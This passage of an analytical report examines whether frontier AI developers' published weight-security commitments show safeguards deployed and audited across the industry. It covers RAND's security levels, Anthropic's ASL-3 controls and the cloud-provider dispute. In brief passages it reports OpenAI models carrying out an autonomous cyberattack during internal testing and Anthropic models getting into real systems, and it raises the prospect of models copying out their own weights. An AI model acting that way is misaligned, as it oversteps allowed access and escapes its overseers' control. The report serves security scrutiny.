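# Do AI developers' published security commitments show that safeguards are deployed and audited across the industry?

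## What is being protected, and what the claim of broad audited deployment means

Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable artificial intelligence models, publish statements about how they protect those models from theft and tampering. Some are policies that require stronger protection for more capable models, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, both from 2023. Others describe safeguards that companies say they already run. Outsiders can't see these systems, so they have to judge how much the statements reveal about them.

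It is a strong claim that developers across the industry have deployed such safeguards and that independent auditors have checked them. To judge it, readers need to know what the safeguards protect, who is likely to try to steal it, and what must be true for a safeguard to count as "deployed" or "audited".

### Model weights and what a thief gets

A model's weights are the billions of numbers, adjusted during training, that hold what the model has learned. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by the US research organisation RAND that supplied much of the field's vocabulary, concentrated on weights because all the expensive inputs (computing power, training data and improvements in method) end up in them. Reports at the time put the training cost of OpenAI's GPT-4 at $78 million and that of Google's Gemini Ultra at nearly $200 million. Using finished weights is much cheaper. RAND estimated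 the cost at under half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one), a figure that is now dated but still a fair guide to the proportions.

This gap between the cost of making a model and the cost of running it sets weight theft apart from ordinary data theft. Someone who copies weights, unlike someone who copies a customer database, has a nearly complete working model. Running it requires only hardware and the architecture, meaning the plan by which the numbers fit together, which a thief may be able to infer from the weights. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), RAND's follow-up on protecting research know-how, explains that a stolen training method helps only an organisation with the chips, data and engineers to exploit it, whereas a weight file is useful as soon as it arrives.

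The thief also escapes the developer's supervision. A company that serves its model over the internet can refuse requests, watch for abuse and close accounts, but it can't do this when a copy runs on someone else's machines. Thiergart (2025), co-lead of a cross-industry group on the highest level of protection, pointed out in the talk *Security* that the new owner can also strip out the safety training. Once the file has spread, the company can't recall it. RAND counted at least one known case, arguably two, in which a leading model of its day leaked irreversibly, citing press accounts of a Meta model in 2023 and a Mistral model in early 2024.

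Model weights are in some ways easier to protect than training techniques, which can leak in a phone call. Frontier weights run to terabytes, which makes an unauthorised copy easier to spot or block. Most people who work with a model also never need to read the whole file, so a company can give them a narrow software interface that doesn't expose the weights.

### Who might take them

An OpenAI spokesperson, in The Indian Express' *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years*, named insiders, cybercriminals and nation-states as the attackers the company guards against. Insiders are the least intuitive of these and may be the hardest to stop, since employees already have access that outsiders must gain. In October 2026 US prosecutors charged an OpenAI engineer with hiding a recording device in an executive conference room. This is an allegation and doesn't concern weights,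 but defenses against outsiders don't prevent this kind of conduct.

Politicians worry most about theft by states. Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House select committee on China, wrote to the heads of five American AI companies to ask about attempts to steal their model weights, and warned that a Chinese theft could wipe out the US lead. In the Reuters story *Un responsable démocrate de premier plan demande aux entreprises spécialisées dans l'IA*, Alper noted that few cases of malicious actors stealing weights are publicly known. This offers limited reassurance, because many of the national security experts RAND consulted said that the vast majority of the well-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. The small number of known thefts is therefore consistent with either good defences or skilled thieves.

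### RAND's attack vectors and security levels

RAND interviewed about thirty experts, including security staff at frontier companies and government specialists, and compiled 38 attack vectors, or distinct ways of getting closer to the weights. They fall into nine groups and include exploiting unpatched software, tricking an employee into revealing a password, bribing an employee, planting a job candidate, compromising a supplier and breaking in with guns.

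The experts then scored each vector from 1 to 5 for each of five classes of attacker. The score was a rough estimate of the likelihood that a single operation by that class could carry out the attack against an average technology company. If a vector scored above 1 for a class, the security level meant to stop that class included the defence against that vector. RAND adjusted the results over several rounds of consultation. Eight vectors scored 1 for the three weakest classes and higher for at least one of the two strongest, so a company that plans only for criminals could overlook them.

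For each level, the table lists the attacker, with the budgets that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues reprint from the 2024 work, and one measure that RAND places at that level.

| Level | Attacker it should likely stop | Size of the operation | Example measure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 | A second proof of identity at login |
| SL2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 | Weights on servers only, never on laptops |
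| SL3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | Ten professionals, several months, up to $1 million; or one insider with real access | More than one person must authorise sensitive access |
| SL4 | Routine operations by leading state agencies | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million | Hardware that limits how fast data can leave |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion | Weights on a completely isolated network, except in production use |

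The levels are cumulative, and strength in one area doesn't make up for a weakness in another. Excellent network security doesn't stop a bribed engineer or protect a forgotten copy of the weights. Evidence that one safeguard works therefore doesn't show that the others do.

RAND warned against treating the levels as grades that a company passes or fails, calling its benchmarks "neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime". Its experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed about the higher levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. They also disagreed about whether limiting outgoing data helps and whether a company must reduce the number of people with access to the low tens. A developer that announces "SL3" has therefore not passed a fixed test that an auditor could repeat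 line by line. RAND also left tampering outside its scope, so even a well-supported level covers only theft, although developers promise to protect against both.

In 2024 RAND considered SL5 "currently not possible". RAND's later *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* describes heavily isolated facilities for running models and argues that developers could build them today with proven technology if they accepted limited connectivity, fixed software and restricted physical access. It recommends detailed design and prototyping as the next step, so it is not evidence that any developer runs such a facility.

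Thiergart guessed in May 2025 that most frontier developers were finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3, with perhaps a few starting on SL4 and some much further back. She said that this was her own estimate and that none of it had been stated publicly. She also said that model weights were sometimes still kept on researchers' laptops, which the SL2 benchmark rules out. Her guess is informed, but it is more than a year old and nobody outside the companies could check it.

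### Misuse and runaway agents are separate problems

Developers publish a lot about safety, and much of it concerns safeguards that have nothing to do with who can copy the weights.

Safeguards against misuse, such as training a model to refuse and screening requests with software, limit what customers can get a model to do through ordinary access. Distillation, in which someone trains a new model on the outputs of an existing one, is a borderline case between misuse and weight security. The NSA, CISA and the FBI have accused China-based companies of doing this to American models (Townsend, 2026, *US Agencies Warn China Is Systematically Extracting Frontier AI Capabilities*). RAND includes distillation among its 38 attack vectors because the attacker ends up with an imitation of the model. But the attacker never touches the weight file, so a rule about which employees may open that file does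 not prevent distillation.

OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* reports an internal test in which automated attackers tried to recover the hidden reasoning that a model produces on its way to an answer. Their average success rate was 54.0% against GPT-6 Astra with its original safeguards and 0.2% against GPT-6.2 Astra with updated ones. Most security statements don't offer a measured result like this. But the test covered only hidden reasoning, so the result is not evidence that the model's weights are secure, though it could easily be mistaken for that.

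Agent containment means keeping an AI system that acts on its own inside the boundaries its developer has set. *AISN #78* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that in July 2026 the model-sharing platform Hugging Face announced it had detected an autonomous cyberattack, and that OpenAI revealed days later that its own models had carried it out during internal testing. An attack like that can happen even if the models' weights never leave the data centre. Containment and weight security would overlap if a model tried to copy its own weights out, and for this reason Thiergart argues that developers should treat their models as a new type of insider. A cap on outgoing data might serve both purposes, but a company that has one still needs separate evidence that its agents stay within their boundaries.

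### Six steps from a published safeguard to a broad one

"Developers have deployed audited safeguards" packs several claims into one sentence. Six things have to be true:

1. Published: the developer has stated publicly that the safeguard exists or will exist.
2. Designed: it has worked out how the safeguard operates, on which systems and against which attackers.
3. Implemented: the safeguard runs on the systems it is supposed to cover.
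4. Operating effectively: it worked as described throughout a stated period, and tests of its records bear this out.
5. Audited: an independent party checked the claim against stated criteria, using non-public evidence, and reported a conclusion.
6. Broad: all of this holds at most major developers.

A developer might announce on its website that it requires two-party authorization, meaning that no employee can reach the weights until a second employee approves. The developer can be sincere even if nobody there has yet decided what counts as reaching the weights, who may approve whom, or what happens when a server fails at night and only one engineer is awake.

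Even if the rule is well designed and switched on for the main weight store, one person can still take the weights if a single login opens the copy a research team keeps for experiments. RAND lists less secure copies among its attack vectors and asks for protection in five environments (training, research, internal use, the public service and customers' own premises).

Suppose the company finds the stray copy and brings it under the rule. Over the next six months, one busy manager approves four hundred requests, most of them within seconds, and engineers start routinely using an emergency bypass that nobody reviews. The software never malfunctions, but the second person's approval no longer adds any protection. Someone could discover this only by reading the logs.

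A better-run company might avoid all of these failures. Its approvers read the requests, its bypass triggers a review, and its internal security team samples the logs and finds them in order. The public still has only the company's word for this. That doesn't make the safeguard any less real, and RAND accepts that companies hold security details they can't responsibly disclose. But an audit would give outsiders an independent reason to believe in the safeguard. Audits vary a good deal in how much they examine, so an audit report establishes the fourth step only if the auditor tested the rule over time.

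Finally, an auditor tests six months of records at this company and reports that the rule worked. The report is good evidence that this one rule worked at this one developer, on the systems and dates the audit covered, but it doesn't show where the developer's competitors are on the list.

Companies don't always move through the steps in this order. A company may run a safeguard for years without ever publishing it, and an auditor may examine a design that the company hasn't yet deployed. Each step therefore needs its own evidence. If that evidence is missing, the step is unproven, but this doesn't show that the safeguard is absent.

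### Which developers count, and why open-weight models don't

The sixth step depends on which companies count as major. The five counted here are Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI (called xAI in many documents). They are the five that Khanna wrote to, and each trains general-purpose models at or near the frontier and keeps the weights of at least some of them private. "Most" therefore means three or more. Another list would be defensible, but this one is short enough to check company by company.

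Open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, fall outside the question. RAND notes that securing particular copies of a model has no value once its developer has published it. The developer also loses its safeguards on use, which Justin Cappos, a cybersecurity professor at New York University, called "effectively meaningless" on such models in CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*. Publishing weights is still a deliberate choice, and more than seventy companies, including Google and Microsoft, signed a letter in July 2026 urging policymakers not to prohibit it.

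This is also why no Chinese company is on the list. Most of China's leading developers release their best models openly, according to 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*. In a joint report on Chinese models, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found that open-weight distribution is a deliberate strategy backed by state policy and capital. The same question still applies to any weights those companies keep private. The exclusion also applies model by model to the five American companies. If Meta publishes one model's weights and keeps another's private, only the private weights still need guarding.

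## How weight-access controls work, as Anthropic describes them

Anthropic published *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* in May 2025, when it released the model Claude Opus 4. The report describes individual weight-security controls in enough detail for a reader to work out what each one does and how someone could check it.

Anthropic sorts its safeguards into numbered AI Safety Levels (ASLs) and applies higher levels to more dangerous models. The numbers don't correspond to RAND's SL1 to SL5. A model needs level 3 once it can significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic hadn't determined that Opus 4 could do this but couldn't rule it out, so it applied the stronger protections as a precaution. Some of these protections filter what customers can get out of the model, while the ASL-3 Security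 Standard deals with theft of the weights.

Anthropic considered six kinds of attack: attacks on employees' devices, on suppliers, on buildings and staff, and on cloud systems; attempts to exceed an account's existing access; and removal of the data itself. The four controls it describes at greatest length are two-party authorization, egress bandwidth limits, software allowlisting and change management. It says much less about the records these controls leave. Most of those records can be inferred from how the controls work, though, since a system can't require a second approval without registering who gave it.

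### Two-party authorization

At Anthropic, an employee who needs access to the weights first proves their identity with a physical security key, a small device used alongside the login, and then writes down why they need access. A second person has to approve the request. The system then opens access for a limited period and closes it automatically.

An attacker who steals a password can't use it without the key, and one who takes over a whole account still needs a colleague of the account's owner to agree. Access expires automatically, so fewer people have it at any moment and the security team has less to monitor.

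In October 2024, Anthropic's non-binding plans already included removing "persistent, high-privilege access to model weights" and giving researchers tools that don't expose the weights, according to the page that tracks changes to its policy (Anthropic, 2026). If researchers can do their ordinary work with these tools, they will rarely need to request access to the weights, and approvers will have time to read each request properly.

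A system like this should record who made each request, when, for which weights, and why, as well as who approved it and when access ended. The storage system that holds the weights should separately log every time a person or program reads them.

An inspector would do best to start with the storage log, sampling reads and checking that each had an approved request in force at the time. Starting with the requests would miss any read made without one. The inspector could also check whether requesters and approvers were different people, how long approvals took, and whether approvers ever refused a request. They could also easily test the control by making a request, having approval withheld, and confirming that access stays blocked.

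Anthropic's description covers "any employee" who needs access. But the machines that serve customers also read the weights continuously, without an employee requesting access. An inspector would need a list of the automated accounts these machines use and an explanation of what controls those accounts, which depends largely on who can change the software the machines run.

### Egress bandwidth limits

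An egress bandwidth limit caps how fast data can leave the environment that holds the weights. A chatbot's answers are short text, so a company can serve customers while sending out far less data than a frontier model's weights contain. Someone trying to send the weights out would have to do it slowly or cause a conspicuous surge in traffic, which security systems could then block. Anthropic describes this control as more experimental than its other main ones, which it describes as established practice at security-conscious organisations.

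The figures in the table are illustrative because Anthropic's report gives neither the size of its weight files nor the limits it has set. They are based on a one-terabyte file, which is 8 trillion bits. Dividing that size by the permitted rate gives the time a full copy would take.

| Limit on outgoing data | Time to send 1 terabyte | Share of the file gone after 24 hours |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 megabits a second | about 9.3 days | about 11% |
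| 100 megabits a second | about 22 hours | all of it |
| 1 gigabit a second | about 2.2 hours | all of it |

A file twice as large takes twice as long. A limit ten times lower takes ten times as long.

These limits slow a transfer but don't stop it. At 10 megabits a second, a thief who goes unnoticed for ten days still gets the entire file. The delay helps only if someone detects the transfer and cuts it off before it finishes. If the security team needs 24 hours to notice unusual traffic and react, the outcome depends on which limit is set. With the lowest limit in the table, the thief gets about a ninth of the file, which isn't a working model. With the highest, the thief has the whole file almost 22 hours before the team reacts.

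This may be one reason RAND's experts disagreed about whether limits on outgoing data help. The answer depends on how quickly a company can detect and respond, which varies by company.

Anthropic called its limits "preliminary" and expected to lower them "over time" until a thief would find it very difficult to remove the weights before being detected. This implies that the limits of May 2025 weren't yet that low. The company said that setting limits had already improved its ability to detect and respond to problems, because it had to find out what data was leaving its systems and why. It also said it might eventually have to keep weights on networks with no outside connection, and that the limits were a step towards this.

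Useful records would include the limit and every change to it, measurements of outgoing traffic, the alerts that traffic triggered, and what staff did about each alert. There should also be a list of approved exceptions, since the company sometimes has a good reason to move a large file, such as when it delivers a new model to a cloud provider.

An inspector could confirm that the limit applies to the environment's total outflow, then arrange with the company to send out a large file of meaningless data and time how long the alarm and the response take. Comparing that time with the time needed to transfer the company's actual weights would show fairly directly whether the control works. The company could publish the ratio of the two times without revealing either one.

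### Software allowlisting

An allowlist lets a device run only programs the company has approved. It blocks all others, even harmless ones, whereas most antivirus programs look for software identified as harmful.

When an employee opens a program, the device checks the program's identity against a list of approved programs. If it finds a match, the program starts; otherwise, the device blocks it and can log the attempt. An employee who needs a new program has to request it. Anthropic's October 2024 plans included a strict approval process, centrally managed rules and detailed logs.

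Anthropic pairs the allowlist with software that monitors its devices for suspicious behaviour, and claims that together they block "less sophisticated malware". This claim is modest and believable. The control protects the weights only indirectly, by making it harder for an outsider to take over an employee's laptop and use it to get further into the company's systems.

The relevant records are blocked attempts, additions to the allowlist with the approver's name, and each device's current settings. The settings are the most informative. An inspector can compare the company's laptop inventory with the devices that report an active allowlist, and any laptop that appears only in the inventory needs an explanation. The inspector can then try to run a harmless unapproved program on a sample of devices. The 2024 plans included enforcing the allowlist on "every endpoint", meaning every device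 that staff use. The 2025 report says that Anthropic has deployed the allowlist but doesn't give the share of devices it covers.

### Change management

Most of the other controls, including the requirement for a second approval, the cap on outgoing data and the list of permitted programs, are settings or code that someone can edit. Change management governs who may alter them, so a weakness in change management can undermine all the other controls.

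Anthropic's tightened rules apply to the code repositories that contain model weights and security infrastructure. An engineer who proposes a change there signs it with a cryptographic key, which ties the change to the key's holder. A designated team owns the code for the most critical parts, and some changes need additional reviews before they take effect.

Anthropic also uses Claude to help review routine changes, especially in less sensitive files and for small updates to changes a reviewer has already approved. It says this keeps engineers productive, which may well be true. But it complicates the idea of review by a second person, and an inspector would want to know which changes a person read and which were reviewed mainly by Claude.

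This is probably the easiest of the four controls to audit after the fact, because version-control software already records each change along with its author, signature, reviewers and time. An inspector can take a random sample of changes and check each for a valid signature, a reviewer other than the author, and approval from the team that owns the code. The inspector should then look at the history of the review rules, including any time someone switched a rule off for an emergency and how long it stayed off.

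### What Anthropic claims, and against which attackers

In its announcement of the new protections, Anthropic counted more than 100 security controls. The longer report describes more than 100 *new* controls, so it isn't clear whether the total includes protections the company already had. Neither document gives the full list. The count would be hard to use in any case, since another company might divide the same protections into a different number of controls.

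The report is more specific in places. Anthropic says that 5.2% of its employees worked in security or closely related roles, just inside the 5 to 10% its policy expected. It also lists work still to do, including "resolving and reducing exceptions and bypasses to our controls" and better tracking of how promptly staff resolve them. Mature security programmes have exceptions too, and Anthropic deserves credit for mentioning its own. But it doesn't say how many there were, which controls they affected or how long they had been open. An exception covering a storage system with a full copy of the weights would matter more than most of the hundred controls.

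Anthropic also decided for itself that it had met the standard. Under version 2.2 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), staff write a report arguing that the standard has been met, and the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision. They then share their decision with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps oversee the company. Outside experts may give feedback, but the policy doesn't require their agreement.

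The standard covers attacks by hacktivists, criminal groups, terrorist organisations, corporate espionage teams, employees, and state programmes that attack many targets at once without singling out Anthropic. It excludes attacks by state programmes that single out Anthropic and by about ten non-state groups that have comparable resources and can build new attacks from software flaws nobody else knows about.

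Anthropic leaves these attackers out because testing should confirm that its model wouldn't add much to the harm they can already do. This makes sense if the worry is an amateur getting a biological weapon, because a capable state doesn't need Claude to get one. It makes less sense for Khanna's worry about theft by China, because the standard excludes targeted operations by leading states. Anthropic may have some protection against such an operation, but it doesn't claim any under ASL-3.

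The policy lists "internal employees" among the attackers it covers, but a footnote excludes many of them. Anthropic promises robust controls against "basic" insiders, defined as people who have neither persistent nor temporary access to systems that process the weights. People who have such access, or can request it, are "sophisticated" insiders, and the standard doesn't cover them. This definition depends only on access, not on skill or cunning, so a careless junior engineer with permission to request the weights counts as sophisticated.

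By this definition, the ASL-3 standard doesn't require protection against anyone who can use the two-party system to request the weights. The system probably helps against such a person and may stop them, but Anthropic claims only that it protects against a compromised account, meaning an outsider who has taken over an employee's login. RAND's SL3 does cover insiders with real access, so a company could meet ASL-3 and fall short of SL3 on this point.

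Until 14 May 2025, the policy had explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", a much smaller group. Anthropic described the change as a minor revision. It took effect in the same month as the ASL-3 protections, so Anthropic never announced that it met the earlier, broader standard. The company may have found that it couldn't stop its own trusted staff and narrowed the promise to fit, or it may never have meant to promise this and was correcting an imprecise footnote. The published documents don't show which explanation is right.

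### The dispute over cloud providers

Customers can use Claude through Amazon, Google and Microsoft, so copies of the weights sit on those companies' machines. All three have their own interests in AI. In *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* (2025), a post on the forum LessWrong, Habryka argues from this that Anthropic is probably breaking its own policy.

Anthropic promises protection against corporate espionage teams, and Habryka takes this to include any such team at Amazon, Google or Microsoft. He argues that neither of two exclusions should apply to these companies. The first is for sophisticated insiders, and he says people naturally read "insiders" as Anthropic's own staff. He rejects the second, for about ten exceptionally capable groups, because an attack by a cloud provider wouldn't need state backing or unknown software flaws, and because a list that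 included these companies would soon exceed ten names.

Holden, replying from Anthropic's side, thought the May 2025 amendment had already put this threat out of scope. He argued that people with authorized access pose similar security problems whoever employs them, and cited a definition from the US cybersecurity agency CISA that seemed to support his reading. Habryka answered that he had asked between five and fifteen people, many with some background in security, and that none read the word Holden's way. He estimated about a 75% chance that a neutral third party would side with him.

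Habryka's next premise is that the weights are in many ordinary data centres, which he infers from the number of regions where the cloud companies offer Claude. Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, replied that Anthropic extends its ASL-3 protections to every environment where it deploys models and had made no exceptions for cloud providers. He didn't dispute the premise, but said he couldn't discuss particular partnerships.

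The May 2025 report partly supports him. It says partners must implement "equivalent security controls", including multi-factor authentication, code review by more than one person, audit logs, protection against insider threats and approval of access for model deployments. The list doesn't mention egress bandwidth limits or software allowlisting, though it may not be complete. Such requirements also work only if the partner configures its systems correctly. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes three incidents, in which its models got into real computer systems, to a misconfiguration in an outside evaluation environment. Those incidents concerned the models' actions rather than who could copy the models, but they show how a safeguard can fail on another organization's machines.

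Habryka said that if a senior executive at a cloud company approved the theft, that company's team would have almost unrestricted physical access to the machines, and Anthropic would have little independent means of noticing. Holden doubted that these companies have teams whose job is to steal from partners, or that executives would go along with it. Habryka largely agreed that an attack was unlikely. He guessed that there was a 50% chance that at least one of the three companies had a team capable of it, and about a 6% chance that any of them would think an attempt worth the risk within the next year. His complaint was that the policy promises protection against a class of attacker without requiring that the attacker be likely to try. That reading of the policy seems right, although he offered no data for the 6% figure.

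The last premise is that a competent team with physical access to the machines could extract the weights. Another commenter replied that being in the building doesn't give cloud staff access to customers' data, and pointed to Amazon's Nitro system, which Amazon designed so that none of its own personnel can read what customers run. The security firm NCC Group reviewed that design and found no gaps in the claim. Habryka replied that current data-centre hardware can't resist someone with unlimited physical access. He pointed out that Anthropic had published a paper on what such protection would require, and took the paper as a sign that the data centres didn't yet have it. The Nitro review is the only independent evidence either side offered, and it covers one provider.

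The footnote defines sophisticated insiders by their access to "systems that process model weights". Late in the thread, Habryka pointed out that this describes perhaps two or three thousand people at a cloud company, whereas he and others had expected the exclusion to cover 50 to 100. Holden said that he had been thinking of people with authorized access to the weights themselves, and that even after asking around he wasn't sure why the footnote was worded that way.

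On the literal wording, a technician who can log in to the right machines at a cloud provider is a sophisticated insider, and Anthropic promises nothing about them. On Holden's reading, the same technician has no authorization, so the exclusion doesn't apply and Anthropic's controls have to stop them. Holden's impression was that they do, though he said the decision wasn't his and that he didn't know every detail of how the company had vetted its partners' controls. The literal reading keeps Anthropic within its policy by narrowing what it promised, while Holden's reading requires somebody to show that the controls work in other companies' buildings.

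Habryka made a good case that the policy was unclear about who it covered, but he didn't show that anyone at a cloud provider could take the weights, and he said he wasn't certain. Clinton, who was in a position to know, answered directly but gave no evidence that an outsider could check, though he may have had good reasons for that. The thread went no further on that question. Habryka suggested that Anthropic name the major cloud providers as an exception, choose a different word, or at least define "insider". Holden said he would push for clearer text in the next version.

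### What the 2026 policy and risk reports say

The next major version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.0, took effect on 24 February 2026 and removed the disputed text instead of clarifying it. It doesn't list the attackers that ASL-3 covers or define "insider". In one place it uses "insider" for AI systems as well as people, as Thiergart does.

Anthropic says in the new version that it will "maintain or improve on" its ASL-3 protections. It describes the filters against misuse in some detail and then refers to "a number of noteworthy security controls". The new version doesn't name two-party authorization or egress bandwidth limits. Anthropic says the specifics may change as long as the measures stay equally robust or get stronger. In an appendix, Anthropic explains that it found fixed lists of controls too rigid for future models and now prefers to ask what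 argument a developer should be able to make about its risks.

It is reasonable for a company not to promise a particular control, because it may then have to keep that control after finding a better one. But while an inspector can test whether a second person approved a request, someone would have to decide how to compare today's measures with those of May 2025 before an inspector could test whether they are "equally robust".

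In the new version, Anthropic also separates what it will do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It says developers would likely need security roughly in line with RAND's SL4 for models that could help expert teams create new biological weapons, or that could dramatically speed up AI research. This is a recommendation that Anthropic says it can't commit to following alone. Its own plan for models that speed up research includes ambitious security research projects and collecting logs of all critical development work, which staff would search with AI for signs of trouble. If Anthropic carries out the logging plan, an auditor would have far more records to examine. Under the previous policy, models that dramatically accelerate AI progress would have needed at least the ASL-4 Security Standard, which was meant to protect weights against state-level attackers.

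Anthropic is now supposed to describe its current controls, and discuss how effective they are, in Risk Reports that it has to publish every three to six months. It also commits to keeping its practice in line with what a Risk Report describes, or to reporting noteworthy departures. This rule is useful because others can later hold the company to its description, and it works best when that description is precise.

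The first of these reports, from February 2026, runs to about a hundred pages and has an appendix of about two pages on model weight security, including a part on notable controls. Anthropic used the same headings in its separate report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. Two pages are enough to summarise the main controls, but not to present test results for a hundred controls.

The appendix has changed since then. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the latest edition, lists weight security among the parts that Anthropic revised because its models were getting better at hacking. The revision is sensible because the limits and allowlists of May 2025 were meant for the attackers of that time, and a criminal group with a capable AI model may now be able to do things that only a state could do then.

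### Whether the planned audit took place

In the October 2024 version of its policy, Anthropic (2024) expected independent validation of its threat models and risk assessments, "a sampling-based audit of the operating effectiveness of the defined controls", and regular tests by well-known outside experts who would try to break in. Of these checks, the sampling-based audit would test two-party authorization against its logs.

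Anthropic promised only to "develop plans" for these audits and to share the findings with management. It didn't promise to publish the findings, and it didn't require an outsider to carry out the sampling. Version 2.2 kept the same wording in May 2025.

In its May 2025 report, Anthropic says that outside parties audited the initial design of the ASL-3 controls and made important suggestions for improving it. Anthropic also consulted an external partner on whether its list of threats was complete, and it describes continuing work with outside specialists who simulate attacks. It doesn't name the auditors, give their criteria or describe what they found. Anthropic changed the design in response to the audit, and auditing a design doesn't test whether the controls worked over time.

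The report's discussion of operating effectiveness is mostly about future work. Anthropic says it will continue to have third parties review its risk assessments, the design of its security measures and "their effectiveness". It also holds several security certificates that required audits, but it doesn't say whether any of those audits covered the new ASL-3 controls.

Neither the report nor the policy's version history includes a result from the sampling-based audit or any statement that it took place. Anthropic may have done the audit and shown the findings only to management, which is all the policy required.

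A related check may have lapsed. Version 2.2 required the company to re-approve its ASL-3 safeguards at least once a year, to confirm that they were still suitable and soundly implemented. The first anniversary would have fallen in May 2026, but version 3.0 replaced the policy three months earlier. The new version has no yearly re-approval and no sampling-based audit. It relies on regular Risk Reports, internal reviews and two kinds of outside review.

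In one type of review, a third party checks about once a year whether Anthropic followed the policy's main procedures. Under the policy, this review will focus on "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes", so a reviewer could confirm, without examining access logs, that Anthropic published its Risk Reports on time.

The other is an external review of a Risk Report. Anthropic must obtain one only if the report covers models capable enough to transform AI research and the public version omits information a reader would need to judge the risk. The reviewers receive a nearly unredacted version and publish their assessment. They must be experts in testing AI models for dangerous abilities, which takes different skills from auditing access controls. They judge whether the report's reasoning and information are adequate, and under the policy they don't receive the logs. A good reviewer could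 notice that the section on weights was vague, but couldn't find out whether the second approver had been reading the requests.

Anthropic widened this arrangement in April 2026, when version 3.2 gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to request an external review itself. The Trust had not used that power for the August report, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. METR, an outside evaluation group, reviewed the February report's section on models that automate research in its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), but did not review the appendix on weight security.

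## What the other developers publish, and how outsiders have rated it

Anthropic is one of the five companies considered here, so the claim of broad deployment needs comparable evidence from at least two of the other four: OpenAI, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI. All four have published policies that mention weight security. Some of these policies describe what the company already does, while others describe only what it will do once its models become dangerous enough. None explains a single control in as much detail as Anthropic did in May 2025.

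### What the policies have in common

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the safety policies that twelve companies had published for their most advanced models by December 2025. It records which of nine elements each policy contains and quotes the relevant passages. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies had agreed to write such policies, and four more joined later. Eleven of the twelve published policies cover the security of model weights, and the exception is the policy from Naver, a South Korean internet company.

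Nine of the twelve set capability thresholds, and most use them the same way. The company tests a model for a dangerous ability, such as helping a novice build a biological weapon. If the model has it, the company must protect the model's weights against stronger attackers than before.

A policy like this shows little about which safeguards are in place now. A company whose models all fall below the threshold can follow its policy exactly without adding any protection, and the company usually decides where its models fall. Magic, a small developer of coding models, says openly that it will adopt measures based on RAND's recommendations "if and when" it sees evidence that its models are good at the dangerous tasks.

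METR's count also doesn't measure how detailed a policy is. It includes NVIDIA among the eleven for promising to "initially restrict access to model weights to essential personnel" and to apply rigorous protocols. It also includes Cohere, which sets no capability thresholds but lists controls it already uses, including granting access only when someone needs it.

Security levels with the same number can mean different things. G42, an Abu Dhabi company, numbers its levels as RAND does. But G42's level 2 should make theft highly unlikely even by state-sponsored groups, while RAND's SL2 is meant to stop professionals looking for easy targets. G42 also describes its levels 3 and 4 in nearly the same words, so it's hard to tell how much protection moving from one to the other would add.

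METR also looked at what each company planned to do if a model crossed a threshold before its safeguards were ready. Eight policies, including those of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta, set conditions for halting development, but Amazon's and xAI's don't. METR reviewed version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, which the company replaced two months later.

### The texts side by side

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (version 2, April 2025) sets the company's own rules for dangerous models. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026) explains how the company meets new legal requirements. The rows for Google, Meta, SpaceXAI, Microsoft and Amazon are based on the security passages that METR quotes, and "none" in the last column means that the passage mentions no outside check.

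| Developer | Document | Named controls | Attacker in view | Fact or promise | Outside check |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | ASL-3 report, May 2025 | Two-party authorization, egress limits, software allowlist, change management | Criminals, corporate spies, untargeted state attacks; not staff who can request access | Fact, with some work still to do | Audit of the initial design, auditor unnamed |
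| OpenAI | Preparedness Framework, April 2025 | Multi-factor login, logged access, several reviewers for critical changes | "External and internal adversaries" | Promise, for models rated High | Regular third-party audits |
| OpenAI | Frontier Governance Framework, May 2026 | Encryption, multi-party approval, logging, rate limits | Insiders; no class of outsider | Fact | SOC 2 Type II audits, ISO 27001 certificate |
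| Google | Frontier Safety Framework, version 3.0, as of December 2025 | RAND-style levels in place of controls | Depends on the level | Recommendation | None |
| Meta | Frontier AI Framework, as of December 2025 | Access for a small group only | None named | Promise | None |
| SpaceXAI | xAI's Risk Management Framework, as of December 2025 | None for weights | "Motivated non-state actor" | Fact | None |
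| Microsoft | Frontier Governance Framework, as of December 2025 | Encryption, access lists, layered defences | Most cybercrime groups, insiders | Promise, for high-risk models | Third-party attack simulations "where appropriate" |
| Amazon | Frontier Model Safety Framework, as of December 2025 | Encryption, hardware login tokens, isolated networks, logging | None named | Fact, with more promised at a threshold | Certification of the key-management service |
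| Mistral, DeepSeek | Neither is on METR's list of twelve | | | | |

### OpenAI moves from "will require" to "are protected"

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework lists security practices under six headings and introduces them with the words "We will require". They apply to models rated High, the lower of its two danger ratings. Some are close to Anthropic's controls. For instance, changes to critical infrastructure "should undergo multi-person approval and review". The rule on access is looser. Access must be strictly limited and protected by multi-factor login, and it "may require additional approvals". Because those approvals are optional, one person opening the weights alone would not breach the rule.

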